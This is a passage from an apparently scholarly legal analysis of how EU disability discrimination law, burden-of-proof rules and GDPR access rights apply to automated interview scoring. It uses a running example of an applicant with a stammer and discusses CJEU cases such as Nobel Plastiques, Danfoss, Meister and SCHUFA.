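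Which answer applies can depend on what the employer knew. *Dismissal of disabled employee* (2020), a summary by the Danish Supreme Court, reports an August 2015 ruling against a supermarket that had dismissed a worker with rheumatoid arthritis under the 120-day rule. The supermarket knew or should have known that she was disabled, so it should have taken measures to keep her in work. In another case about the same rule, the Danish Supreme Court found no breach because the employer had not been told what two specialist medical certificates contained, and the absences counted towards the 120 days. The company in the running example would compare itself to the second employer, and the applicant would reply that the company had never given anyone a way to tell it about a disability.

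### *Nobel Plastiques*: a scoring system in a factory

DW had worked since 2004 at a Spanish factory that assembled and shaped plastic pipes. In 2011 doctors diagnosed her with epicondylitis, a painful elbow condition, and after each sick leave the medical assessors declared her fit for work "with limitations". In 2016 she repeatedly complained of elbow pain and wrote to the company asking it to adapt her workplace. The company gave her priority for posts handling small pipes, which put less strain on the arm.

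The company then decided to cut jobs and set four criteria for choosing whom to dismiss: working in the assembly and shaping of pipes, productivity below 95%, low multi-skilling (the ability to work in several posts), and a high absence rate. DW met all four. Her productivity was 59.82% and her absence rate 69.55%. In March 2017 the company dismissed her and nine others.

The Spanish court linked her elbow condition to each of the last three criteria. The condition slowed her down, medical limits kept her out of some posts, and her absence rate included sick leave the condition had caused. The court also noted that the company had supplied only an annual productivity figure, without showing which posts and tasks it covered.

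The Court of Justice of the European Union found no direct discrimination, because the criteria applied in the same way to disabled and non-disabled workers and were not inseparably linked to disability. It then treated them as neutral criteria that put disabled workers at a disadvantage. It repeated its reasoning on absence from *HK Danmark*, and held that a disabled worker is in principle "less likely to obtain a good score" on productivity and multi-skilling because of their limited capacity. Neither DW nor the Spanish court had to produce figures for other disabled workers.

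The outcome then depended on whether the company had accommodated DW before dismissing her. The Spanish court had to decide whether the small pipes were enough, taking into account that the labour inspectorate had reported that every post she rotated through still strained the upper limbs.

*Nobel Plastiques* is the Court's closest judgment to a case about a hiring algorithm. The company scored its workers, set thresholds, applied them to everyone alike and used the results to choose whom to dismiss. An interview score with a cut-off works the same way. In the running example, the applicant can argue that the employer scored speech, that people who stammer are less likely to score well, and that the employer offered no other format. On the Court's reasoning, those three points amount to indirect discrimination.

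The applicant's argument is stronger than DW's in one respect. Productivity measures the work itself, and an employer has an obvious interest in it, whereas ninety seconds of fluent speech is weak evidence of whether someone can keep accounts. The argument is weaker in two other respects. The factory's criteria were written down, while the applicant does not know what the software scored. The factory also knew about DW's elbow. Whittle thought the words "where needed in a particular case" suggested that an employer must know of the disability, though he left open whether it is enough that the employer should have known.

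The two-forms view has an advantage for applicants here, which its opponents tend to overlook. Indirect discrimination concerns the effect of a practice, and the definition applies whether or not the employer knew who would suffer from it. A company that has accommodated nobody, for whatever reason, cannot use the accommodation exception as the Court reads it, and would have to justify the interview itself.

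How the two exceptions fit together is still unclear. In *Nobel Plastiques* the Court did not ask whether cutting jobs for economic reasons was a legitimate aim. In *Ruiz Conejero*, which concerned a Spanish law allowing dismissal for intermittent absences, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) considered only the justification exception. In *Pauni* (2025), which concerned an Italian limit on sick leave with no special provision for disabled workers, it combined the two. The limit was permissible if it went no further than necessary to ensure that workers were able and available to work, and if it did not interfere with the duties in Article 5. On that approach, a company with a good reason for its interview would still have to allow adjustments.

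### What a disadvantage looks like in numbers

In a hypothetical example, two companies use the same recorded interview with the same cut-off, and one applicant in a hundred has a stammer.

| | Large company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a stammer | 1,980 | 495 |
| Of these, passed | 1,188 (60%) | 297 (60%) |
| Applicants with a stammer | 20 | 5 |
| Of these, passed | 4 (20%) | 1 (20%) |
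| Gap in pass rates | 40 percentage points | 40 percentage points |
| 95% interval for the pass rate with a stammer | 8% to 42% | 4% to 62% |
| Chance of so few passes if the true rate were 60% | about 3 in 10,000 | about 9 in 100 |

The gap is the same at both companies, but the evidence is stronger at the large one. The 95% interval gives the range of underlying pass rates that fit the result reasonably well. At the large company, even the top of the range, 42%, is far below the 60% for other applicants, so chance is a poor explanation. At the smaller company, the range includes 60%. Its lawyer could say that four people happened to give weak answers, and the figures alone would not be enough to refute this.

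Narrowing the group makes the problem worse, because the more closely the group matches the applicant, the weaker the statistical evidence becomes. The Directive speaks of persons with "a particular disability", so an applicant with a severe stammer could ask the court to consider only people who also have one. Suppose that two of the smaller company's five applicants have a severe stammer and both fail. If their true pass rate were 60%, both would still fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

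A supplier that serves many employers could pool their results and get a much clearer answer. But that would require knowing which applicants stammer, and most employers never record it.

### Evidence other than statistics

The Directive does not require claimants to prove a disadvantage with statistics. The test is whether a practice "would put" people with a particular disability at a disadvantage, and recital 15 leaves the means of proof to national law. Whittle warned in 2002 that a statistical test would make the ban on indirect discrimination practically useless for disabled people, because the data would rarely exist. He also suggested that "would put" might let a claimant rely on a hypothetical group instead of finding other people who had actually been disadvantaged.

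The Court of Justice has since reasoned in much this way. In both *HK Danmark* and *Nobel Plastiques* it inferred the disadvantage from how the disability affects a person and what the criterion measures. An applicant with a stammer could support the same inference with a speech therapist's evidence about how stammering affects timed answers, or with the supplier's description of the features its system scores. An expert could also record the same answers twice, once fluently and once with a stammer, and compare the scores. A large difference would be good evidence even if only one person with a stammer had ever applied.

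The inference is easier to draw for a pipe factory than for software, because it is easy to see why a painful elbow lowers output. If a supplier replies that its system scores only the words in the transcript and ignores pauses and repetitions, the applicant needs some evidence that the system produces worse transcripts for people who stammer. Studies of real systems can help provide that evidence.

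The indirect route may not protect an applicant with a rare combination of impairments who needs an adjustment that nobody else needs. The Commission's original proposal for the Directive covered practices liable to affect "a person or persons" adversely, but the Council kept only "persons". Such an applicant has no disadvantaged group to point to unless courts accept a hypothetical one, so the choice between the separate-form view and the two-forms view could decide the case.

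### The route through direct discrimination

A refusal to accommodate can also be addressed as direct discrimination, as in two judgments of 2021. In *Tartu Vangla*, Estonian rules set minimum hearing levels for prison officers and required doctors to test them without a hearing aid, although officers could wear glasses or contact lenses for the sight test. A prison dismissed an officer who had served for almost fifteen years because his hearing was below the minimum. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) held that the rules discriminated directly on grounds of disability.

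Direct discrimination is much harder to justify than a neutral practice. The main exception, in Article 4(1), covers a characteristic that is a genuine and determining requirement of the job, provided the requirement is proportionate. The Court accepted that prison officers need to hear well enough to keep people safe. But it found an absolute bar on officers with poorer hearing disproportionate, because the bar prevented any check on whether an officer could do the job with a hearing aid or whether the prison could make some other adjustment.

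*Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (*Komisia*) concerned a blind woman who became a juror at a Sofia court in 2014. She was assigned to a judge's panel but did not sit in any hearings, and her request to move to another judge was unsuccessful. She began to sit in criminal cases only in 2016, after a reform introduced electronic allocation of jurors. The Court of Justice again found a difference of treatment based directly on disability. It accepted that some trials depend on visual evidence, but did not accept that this could justify excluding her from every trial.

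The two cases suggest different lessons for hiring. An online test that a blind applicant must take without the extra time a screen reader needs resembles the hearing test without the hearing aid, since both test the person without something that would offset the disability. The comparison is imperfect because the Estonian rules were explicitly about hearing, while a time limit applies to everyone and mentions no disability. In *Komisia*, people caused the exclusion and software ended it. A recruiter who watches the applicant's recording and rejects them because of the stammer would discriminate directly, whatever score the software had given.

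### Can an algorithm discriminate directly?

Most lawyers treat biased software as a matter of indirect discrimination because the software applies the same calculation to everyone. But Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some widely used systems may discriminate directly. Under EU law, this argument can build on the Court's own test of whether a criterion is inseparably linked to the protected ground.

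Some systems would plainly meet that test. If a CV screener deducts points when an applicant mentions a disability, the employer is using disability as a criterion, even if nobody meant it to. The definition of direct discrimination does not mention intention. A speech system might also lower an applicant's score for each repeated first sound or blocked syllable. Those are symptoms of a stammer, so a company that deducts points for them is arguably penalising the stammer itself.

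Defenders of the usual approach can cite *Nobel Plastiques*. DW's elbow condition directly caused her low productivity, but the Court still held that the productivity criterion was not inseparably linked to disability, because other workers can be slow too. Pace and pauses in speech also vary with nerves or with speaking a second language. In the invented figures above, four of the twenty applicants with a stammer passed and hundreds of fluent speakers failed, so the link does not seem inseparable.

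A technical reply is that a model can learn to treat a condition as a category only if its training data contains enough examples, and the data may contain almost none for a condition as uncommon as a stammer. The low score may then result from the lack of such examples, with nothing in the model that corresponds to stammering. That looks like a neutral tool that works badly for a minority, which the ban on indirect discrimination is meant to address.

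The classification matters because a company accused of direct discrimination could not defend its interview as an efficient way to handle thousands of applications. It would have to show that fluent speech was a genuine and determining requirement for keeping accounts, which seems hopeless. Claimants therefore find the argument for direct discrimination attractive, and for the same reason courts may hesitate to extend it to every system with uneven results. The argument is persuasive where a claimant can point to a scored feature that describes the disability. The applicant with the stammer cannot do that yet, so indirect discrimination is the safer main claim, with direct discrimination as an alternative if the company has to reveal what its software counts.

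## How the burden of proof moves to the employer

Article 10 of the Directive moves the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination. How far this helps an applicant rejected by software depends on how much they must show before the burden moves, and on whether Article 10 covers a refusal to accommodate.

### The two steps

Claimants can prove fairly easily that an employer treated them unfavourably, but they find it much harder to prove why, as Dawson explains in *Proving Discrimination*, a training paper for the Academy of European Law. The rule addresses this difficulty. The applicant with the stammer can prove the rejection with one email, but the reason for it lies in a score that only the company or its supplier could explain.

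The Court of Justice set out the two steps for a disability claim in *S. Coleman v Attridge Law and Steve Law* (2008), brought by a legal secretary with a disabled son. Ms Coleman alleged that her employer had refused her the flexible hours it gave to parents of non-disabled children, had called her "lazy" when she asked for time off to care for her son, and had threatened to dismiss her for lateness but had not threatened other parents. The Court held that she had to establish facts from which the British tribunal could presume direct discrimination. Her employer would then have to prove that it had not discriminated against her, for instance by showing that objective factors unrelated to her son's disability explained the treatment.

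Ms Coleman could point to what her colleagues received and to remarks she had heard herself, but a candidate who answers five questions alone in front of a webcam has no such evidence.

The applicant must prove the underlying facts in the ordinary way, not merely allege them, but those facts need only support a presumption of discrimination. Dawson (2020), in slides for the same academy, contrasts this presumption with a definite "conclusion" and credits the distinction to *Belov*, a Bulgarian case. The distinction carries less authority than the slides suggest, because the Court declined jurisdiction in *Belov* and the wording comes from the Advocate General. Selanec, also writing for the academy, adds that claimants may still have to produce evidence capable of persuading a court.

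Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, compares several attempts by lawyers to state the threshold more exactly. On one version, the facts must call for an explanation, and discrimination must be one plausible explanation. On another, a court must be able, though not obliged, to find discrimination if the employer explains nothing. Parviainen's own version is stricter and requires the applicant to show that discrimination is probable or likely. The difference could matter in the running example, where a qualified person stammers through a scored interview and is rejected the same evening. That surely calls for an explanation, but a judge might hesitate to call discrimination probable on those facts alone.

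What moves to the employer at the second step matters more for software than for human managers. Salamon, in another set of slides for the academy, distinguishes the task of producing evidence from the task of persuading the court, and notes that a legal system can move one without the other. If only the first moved, the company would have to offer some innocent reason for the score, and the applicant would then have to persuade the judge that it was false. If the task of persuasion moves too, the company loses whenever the judge remains unsure. Article 10 requires the respondent "to prove that there has been no breach", which points clearly to persuasion. A company that cannot find out why its software gave a low score is therefore in a weak position once the burden has moved.

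### Exceptions and national rules

Article 10 does not shift the burden of proof in criminal proceedings, because making defendants disprove an offence would conflict with the presumption of innocence. This exception matters in countries that punish some discrimination as a crime. Belgian law, for example, allowed both criminal and civil proceedings when the Court of Justice decided *Centrum voor gelijkheid van kansen en voor racismebestrijding v Firma Feryn NV* (2008), usually called *Feryn*. An applicant who relies on a prosecution instead of a civil claim cannot rely on the presumption of discrimination.

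Where the other exception applies, the court investigates the facts itself, and a judge can ask the employer for its scoring criteria without waiting for the applicant to build a case. That may help the applicant as much as shifting the burden would, provided the judge knows what to ask for. Administrative courts in some Member States work this way, so the exception is more likely to affect someone who applied to a ministry than to a private company.

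Elsewhere, national law decides what evidence a court may hear and how convincing it must be. Some Member States have used their freedom to favour claimants by writing their own formulas for accommodation claims. Member States cannot make a claim so hard to prove that the right loses its effect. Parviainen reads the Court's judgments as requiring national courts to set a threshold that applicants have a realistic chance of meeting and to share the burden fairly between the parties.

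### Does Article 10 cover a bare refusal?

Article 10 refers only to direct or indirect discrimination, so if the two-forms view is right, it does not shift the burden of proof for a bare refusal to accommodate. Waddington and Broderick (2018) would like the law to be different, but they concluded in *Combatting disability discrimination and realising equality*, a report for the European Commission, that EU law cannot be interpreted as requiring the shift in such cases, because the Directive does not explicitly make an unjustified failure to accommodate a form of discrimination.

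They treated this as a point on which the Directive falls short of the CRPD. The UN committee that monitors the convention wants the burden of proof to shift in civil cases once there are facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and wants any party that relies on a disproportionate burden to prove it. But the committee's recommendations do not bind the Court of Justice.

*Coleman* shows that the wording of Article 10 is less of an obstacle than it looks. Article 10 does not mention harassment either, yet the Court applied it to Ms Coleman's harassment claim because Article 2(3) deems harassment to be a form of discrimination within the meaning of Article 2(1). If the Court holds that a refusal to accommodate is also a form of discrimination under the Directive, Article 10 should therefore apply to it without amendment. But the Directive has no express provision for refusals like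 the one for harassment. Waddington and Broderick also wrote before *HR Rail*, *Ca Na Negreta* and *Bervidi*, in which the Court relied on the CRPD definition, though none of those judgments extended Article 10 to refusals.

An applicant loses less than one might expect if Article 10 does not apply, because the employer's reason, which is the hard question in most discrimination cases, hardly matters in a claim about a bare refusal. A company that offers no written alternative because nobody thought of it has breached Article 5 just as much as one that dislikes hiring people who stammer. The applicant also does not have to prove that the alternative would have been a proportionate burden, since *Ca Na Negreta* implies that the employer must prove a disproportionate one. Beale, in a paper for the academy, similarly argues that whoever asserts a justification should have to prove it, because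 otherwise a claimant might have to disprove it as if it were part of the definition of discrimination.

The company may still argue that the change would not have helped, because its software reads only the transcript and would have scored written answers just as low. If Article 10 applies and the applicant makes it plausible that written answers would have helped, the company probably has to prove that they would not have. If Article 10 does not apply, the applicant has to prove that written answers would have removed the barrier, and needs an expert to do it.

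### What the Court has accepted as enough

The Court of Justice has never ruled on the burden of proof in a case about hiring software. It has dealt with employers that kept their criteria secret, announced a discriminatory policy or refused to answer questions. Several of these cases arose under the directives on sex and race discrimination, whose rules on proof are almost identical to those in the directive that covers disability.

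*Danfoss* (1989) is the closest of these cases to a secret scoring formula. Úřad vlády ČR, the office of the Czech government, summarises it in English in *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*. Danfoss paid supplements on top of basic wages according to mobility, training and length of service, among other things, and employees could not work out why a colleague earned more. A union acting for two women could show only that men in their pay grades earned more on average. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows for a relatively large number of employees that women earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that its practice does not discriminate. Selanec quotes the Court as saying that the employer "will thus be forced to make his system of pay transparent".

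The Court's reasoning on pay extended that of an earlier case against France, in which it condemned an opaque recruitment system because national courts could not supervise it. An applicant can therefore argue that opacity counts against an employer at least as much in recruitment as in pay.

The judgment is also useful for assessing vague criteria. The Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse, so if "mobility" meant the quality of a person's work, the employer could not justify the criterion when it systematically marked women down. If it meant readiness to work variable hours in different places, the employer had to show that this mattered for the tasks. Suppose the software scores the recorded interview for "communication". If that means the quality of the answers, there is no reason to expect people who stammer to give worse answers about accounts, and a consistent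 gap would suggest that the software is measuring something else. If it means fluency, the company has to explain why the accounts department needs it.

*Danfoss* nevertheless required a difference in averages as well as an opaque system. A union can find out what its members earn, but rejected applicants do not know one another, and the applicant in the example has no pass rates to compare. Beale notes that employers often hold the information needed to prove group disadvantage and may even have to collect it, but a company that has never recorded who stammers would say it has none. The Court has never shifted the burden of proof because of opacity alone, and a company that publishes some of its criteria could also argue that its system does not *totally* lack transparency.

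An employer's own public statements can also shift the burden of proof. In *Feryn*, the director of a Belgian door company said publicly that it could not employ "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes. A Belgian equality body sued, and a labour court dismissed the claim because there was no proof that anyone had applied and been rejected because of their ethnic origin. The Court of Justice held that such statements were enough to presume a directly discriminatory recruitment policy, even without an identifiable victim. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that its actual recruitment practice was different. The national court had to verify the facts and decide whether the company's evidence was sufficient.

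An instruction on a careers page that "all candidates must complete the recorded interview and no other format is available" would come close to this. The company would be announcing in advance that it will not accommodate applicants, which is likely to put off people who need another format. It could answer with records of applicants to whom it had offered written questions. The company in the running example published no such statement but gave applicants no way to ask for another format, so a court would have to infer a policy from the missing contact address.

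A supplier's advertising is more doubtful evidence, because the supplier is not the employer. Dawson's slides also list *ACCEPT*, a Romanian case about a football club, in which the Court considered homophobic remarks by a man who presented himself as running the club but had no legal power to recruit for it. The Court focused on how closely the public associated him with the club's management. If a supplier advertises that its software measures vocal confidence, that is weak evidence of the employer's attitude to disabled applicants, but much better evidence of what the software scores.

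In *Kelly* (2011), an Irish university had turned down a teacher for a vocational course (summarised by FRA, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, in *Patrick Kelly v National University of Ireland*). He believed he was better qualified than the least-qualified woman offered a place, and he asked the court to order disclosure of the other applicants' details. The Court of Justice held that the rules on the burden of proof gave him no right to those details. It added that a refusal to disclose could deprive the rules of their effect, and that the Irish court had to check whether this was so. Any right to such information would also be subject to EU rules on confidentiality.

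The Court of Justice's press release on *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) describes a rejected job applicant in much the same position. Ms Meister, a Russian national born in 1961, applied twice to a German company advertising for an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. She suspected discrimination on grounds of sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of the person who got the job. The Court held that a rejected applicant who plausibly meets the advertised requirements is not entitled to know whether the employer hired someone else. But the German court could take into account that the company had refused her any access to information, had not disputed that she had the right expertise, and had not interviewed her after either advertisement.

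*Meister* interprets the Directive in a case brought by a rejected applicant, so an applicant with a stammer would cite it first. The applicant should ask the company in writing what the interview measured, what the score was and whether another format was available, because an employer cannot refuse a request that nobody made. However, the Court treated silence as only one factor among several. A company that ignores every rejected applicant's questions will argue that its silence is unrelated to disability, and a company that replies with two general sentences may avoid having refused *any* access to information.

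The Court applied this approach to a wider set of facts in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six to seven metres up in districts where mostly Roma people lived, and less than two metres up elsewhere. Its rules did not mention ethnic origin. The Court told the Bulgarian court to consider all the circumstances, including that the company used the practice only in districts known to be mainly Roma, claimed that Roma people did most of the tampering, and failed to produce evidence of that tampering when the court asked for it. The practice also covered everyone in the district, including people who had not tampered with a meter. If these facts raised a presumption of discrimination, the company had to prove that only objective factors unrelated to ethnic origin explained the practice.

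*CHEZ* helps applicants because it lets a court consider together facts that prove little separately. An applicant's lawyer might combine a compulsory interview format with no exceptions, a supplier that advertises its speech analysis, and a company that cannot produce any test of the system on people who stammer. But the electricity company in *CHEZ* singled out particular districts, while the hiring company gives everyone the same interview, so these facts point more naturally to indirect than to direct discrimination.

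### The three routes compared

An applicant can challenge a refusal to accommodate in court as a separate form of discrimination (the refusal route), as part of indirect discrimination (the indirect route) or as part of direct discrimination (the direct route). Each route requires different facts from the applicant and a different answer from the employer.

| Route | What the applicant must establish | What the employer must then prove |
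|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A disability, a barrier in the hiring procedure, a change that would have removed it, and the employer's failure to make that change | That it did make a suitable change, that the change would not have helped, or that it would have been a disproportionate burden |
| Indirect | A disability, a requirement that applies to everyone, and facts suggesting that it disadvantages people with that disability | That there is no such disadvantage, or that the requirement is justified and the employer accommodated those who needed it |
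| Direct | A disability, worse treatment than a real or hypothetical person in a comparable situation, and facts suggesting that disability was the reason | That something unrelated to disability explains the treatment, or that the job genuinely requires the characteristic in question, even with accommodation |

An applicant using the refusal route can shift the burden of proof only if the separate-form view is right, so that Article 10 applies, or if national law provides its own shift. The indirect route avoids that dispute because Article 10 names indirect discrimination. An applicant who can describe the failure to accommodate as part of a disadvantageous practice should therefore do so, even though the refusal route looks simpler.

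The direct route requires the most from the applicant, who must connect the treatment to disability. Parviainen identifies three kinds of cases in which the Court has linked treatment to a protected ground that the criterion did not name. The criterion may affect only members of the protected group, as pregnancy does. It may affect all of them, as reserving a benefit for married couples did when same-sex couples could not marry. Or it may exclude the whole group or a clearly defined part of it.

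The last of these matters most for software, because a scoring rule rarely disadvantages every disabled person and nobody else. In *Szpital Kliniczny* (2021), a Polish hospital introduced an allowance for disabled staff, but its terms excluded workers whose disability it already knew about. The Court accepted that this could be direct discrimination even though only some disabled staff lost out. A blind applicant could build on that judgment if an online test's time limit made it impossible for anyone using a screen reader to finish. The applicant with the stammer has a harder case to make, because some people who stammer do pass.

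### Does machine learning keep the burden from moving?

Two articles from 2024 reach opposite conclusions about direct discrimination. Carter (2024), in *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates*, argues that machine learning prevents claimants from making a prima facie case because the systems are statistically complex and closed to outsiders, so an applicant cannot show that a protected ground caused the result. For indirect discrimination, Carter places the main problems later, after the burden has moved and the employer points to objective factors unrelated to discrimination. Carter treats all these problems as a lack of information, and looks to the Charter, data protection law and newer AI legislation to supply it.

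Parviainen thinks the existing rules can be read to let applicants succeed without knowing how the system works. If software ranks women's CVs below comparable CVs from men, the lower ranking is itself the less favourable treatment, however the software calculated it. On this reading, the burden could move to the employer when an applicant shows that they meet the advertised criteria, that they have or are associated with a protected characteristic, that the employer did not choose them, and that a similar test application without signs of the characteristic did better.

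Carter's conclusion is too general, because experts can read the rules that some systems run on. Parviainen mentions an audit of a CV screener in which the best predictors of performance were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. A claimant with that audit could easily raise a presumption of sex discrimination. *Danfoss* also shows that an applicant need not explain a secret system to shift the burden. But Carter is right that much depends on information, since the women in *Danfoss* had wage figures and a union.

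Parviainen relies on a test application to move the burden of proof for CV screeners built on large language models, but also warns that testing these systems is unlikely to be conclusive. A traditional screener gives the same output for the same input, whereas one built on a large language model may not. A single test is weak evidence if results vary. Suppose a system passes 60% of applications whether or not the applicant has a disability. A single pair of tests will still show the non-disabled version passing and the disabled version failing 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). If the true pass rates were 60% for non-disabled applicants and 20% for disabled applicants, the same result would appear 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8), which is only twice as often.

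Repeated testing solves most of the problem of random variation in the software. An expert might submit twenty fluent and twenty stammered recordings of the same answers and find that twelve of the fluent recordings pass but only four of the stammered ones. If stammering made no difference, a gap that large in favour of the fluent recordings would occur in only about one in a hundred such tests. However, the expert needs access to the system, which a single applicant with one interview link does not have, and the supplier may change the model before the case is heard.

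Tests also work better for some characteristics than others. A tester can check a CV screener by deleting a line about a disability and changing nothing else. A stammer affects the whole recording, so the fluent version needs another speaker or a synthetic voice, and the company can attribute any difference in the result to the voice. The tester is also unlikely to have a claim of their own, because the Court held in *Kratzer* (2016) that the Directive does not protect someone who applies only to claim compensation and does not want the job. Test recordings are therefore better used as evidence in a genuine applicant's case.

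Even a perfect set of tests would show that people who stammer get worse results, but not why. Parviainen concedes that inferring how people were treated from their results risks blurring the line between direct and indirect discrimination. The risk is serious for stammering because, in *Nobel Plastiques*, the Court of Justice treated lower scores caused by a disability as indirect discrimination.

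Parviainen also suggests that less evidence should be enough to shift the burden of proof when an employer has ignored its duties to inform applicants. That fits *Meister*, but one supporting argument has weakened. The article took the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive as a sign that EU legislators were ready to go further than *Meister*. Under the proposal, failing to disclose evidence could have triggered a presumption against the defendant. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

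For disability and speech software, Carter's argument about direct discrimination is stronger, at least until someone obtains a list of scored features. Parviainen's methods of proof are sound, but they support a presumption of indirect discrimination more securely than one of direct discrimination. An applicant who relies on indirect discrimination gives up the claim that is harder for the employer to defend, but the burden of proof still moves to the employer.

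### The running example, fact by fact

The applicant has to prove the stammer whichever route they take. A speech therapist's report can show that it is long-term and how it affects timed speech. The invitation email proves that the recorded interview was compulsory and had a ninety-second limit. Screenshots of the application pages prove that there was no box to tick or address to write to for requesting accommodation, if the applicant took them at the time. The rejection email proves the outcome and how quickly it came. Comparing the applicant's CV with the advertisement shows that they met the requirements. The applicant can also write to the company with questions about the interview. A reply will provide some information, and a court can take silence into account under *Meister*.

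If the claim is based on a refusal to accommodate, the stammer, the format and the missing alternative are almost enough to move the burden of proof. The applicant must also show that written answers or a call with a person would have removed the barrier, and a paragraph from the therapist can do that. The burden then moves to the company, if Article 10 or national law allows it. The company must prove either that it offered an alternative, that the alternative would have made no difference, or that it would have been a disproportionate burden.

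The company will probably reply that it did not know about the stammer. If the court requires the applicant to prove that it did, the screenshots become the most important evidence. The company could then point to a help link that the applicant overlooked, and the judge would have to decide whether an ordinary applicant would have found it. An applicant who cannot prove that there was no way to request accommodation may never establish a prima facie case.

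In an indirect discrimination claim, the applicant has to choose which practice to challenge, and the choice affects how much proof they need. If they challenge the scoring software, the company will say that it ignores pauses, and the applicant may need tests to make a disadvantage plausible. The time limit is easier to challenge. Someone who loses thirty of the ninety seconds to blocks and repetitions has a third less time to answer than a fluent speaker, whatever the software does with the recording. A judge can see that without statistics, as the Court saw in *Nobel Plastiques* that a painful elbow would lower productivity.

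The burden should therefore move once the applicant has proved the stammer, the time limit and its effect on people who stammer. What the company knew and how it scored the answers are irrelevant at this stage. To win, the company would have to prove that the limit caused no such disadvantage, or justify the limit. Proving that the model reads only transcripts would not be enough, since a shorter answer produces a shorter transcript.

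The same facts are not enough to shift the burden of proof in a direct discrimination claim. The applicant can show a low score and a rejection, and can compare them with what a fluent person giving the same answers would probably have received, but nothing yet suggests that the company or its software reacted to the stammer itself. The speed of the rejection points to an automatic cut-off, and nobody at the company had watched the recording. The company's silence would add a little, but in *Meister* the Court mentioned silence alongside other circumstances and did not treat it as sufficient on its own.

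If the supplier's technical description shows that the system deducts points for the symptoms of a stammer, the burden should also move to the employer for direct discrimination. The applicant cannot demand that description under Article 10, so any right to see it has to come from data protection law, the EU's AI Act or national procedure.

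## What applicants can find out about the system

Neither the Directive nor *Meister* entitles a rejected applicant to see how an employer made its choice, so the applicant has to get the facts that shift the burden of proof another way. The applicant with the stammer needs to know whether software made the decision, what it measured, how it produced the score and whether a person checked the result. As of December 2026, the best way to find out is through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, was due to add more from August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of its rules on hiring software until December 2027. Both are regulations, so unlike the Directive they bind private employers directly.

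### Asking for the data

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a company that collects personal data must disclose in advance if it will use the data to make certain fully automated decisions. Applicants should therefore save the privacy notice that came with the interview invitation.

After the rejection, the applicant can ask the company for a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The company must answer because it is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It must normally reply free of charge within a month, but can take up to two more months if the request is complex. In *FT* (2023), where a patient wanted dental records in order to sue the dentist, the Court of Justice held that people need not give reasons for a request. An applicant can therefore use the right to prepare a discrimination claim.

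In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked for his script. The Court held that his written answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data, but the exam questions were not. By the same reasoning, the recorded interview, the transcript, the score and any sub-scores are the applicant's personal data, so a request could produce them. The general scoring formula is more like the exam questions and probably falls outside this part of the right.

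The transcript may be the most useful of these. If the software turned a clear but stammered answer about invoices into nonsense, the applicant can give a judge the transcript and the recording to compare. Together they are direct evidence of how the system handles a stammer, and the applicant doesn't need statistics or access to the software.

The company's access records can show whether a person was involved. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man who was both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court held that he could learn when and why staff had looked at it, but normally not their names. If nobody opened the recording between the interview and the rejection that evening, the records should show that.

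The main limit of an access request is that it covers only the person who makes it. An applicant who stammers cannot use it to find out how many others who stammer failed, which they would need for a statistical case. Several rejected applicants could pool their replies if a disability organisation brought them together. A court may also order a company to produce other people's data, but *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023) requires the court to weigh those people's interests first.

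In Germany, applicants may also have to assert a claim before they know what the data will show, because they normally have two months from the rejection to claim compensation, and a reply under the GDPR can lawfully take three. The company may delete the recording once it has no further use for it, but Article 18 of the GDPR lets the applicant prevent this by telling the company that they need the data for a legal claim. They should do so in the same letter as the access request.

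### How the software reached the score

Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least those that Article 22 covers. These are decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The company in the running example used a cut-off to reject the applicant without human review, so it would struggle to argue that Article 22 does not apply.

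Employers more often have a recruiter who confirms what the software recommends. *SCHUFA* (2023) deals with a similar arrangement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her, it gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that only the bank had made a decision.

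The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the agency would have had no duty to explain the score and the bank would have been unable to explain it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. An applicant would need to show something similar about a company's recruiters, but only the company has the figures. The Court's reasoning would fit well if recruiters confirmed 98 of every 100 low scores, but hardly at all if they overturned 30.

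A nominal human check does not take a decision outside Article 22 GDPR. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) point out that the reviewer must have the training and authority to depart from the software's proposal. They add that before *SCHUFA*, a common view was that Article 22 did not apply where someone really examined the individual case, even if that person tended to trust the machine too much.

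*SCHUFA* also raises the question of whom applicants should ask for information. A credit agency scores people by its own methods and for its own business. An interview supplier might act only on the employer's instructions, in which case the employer is the controller. Applicants cannot know the terms of the contract, so they should write to both the supplier and the employer.

The Court explained what "meaningful information" means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain to her, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how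 far different data about her would have changed the outcome.

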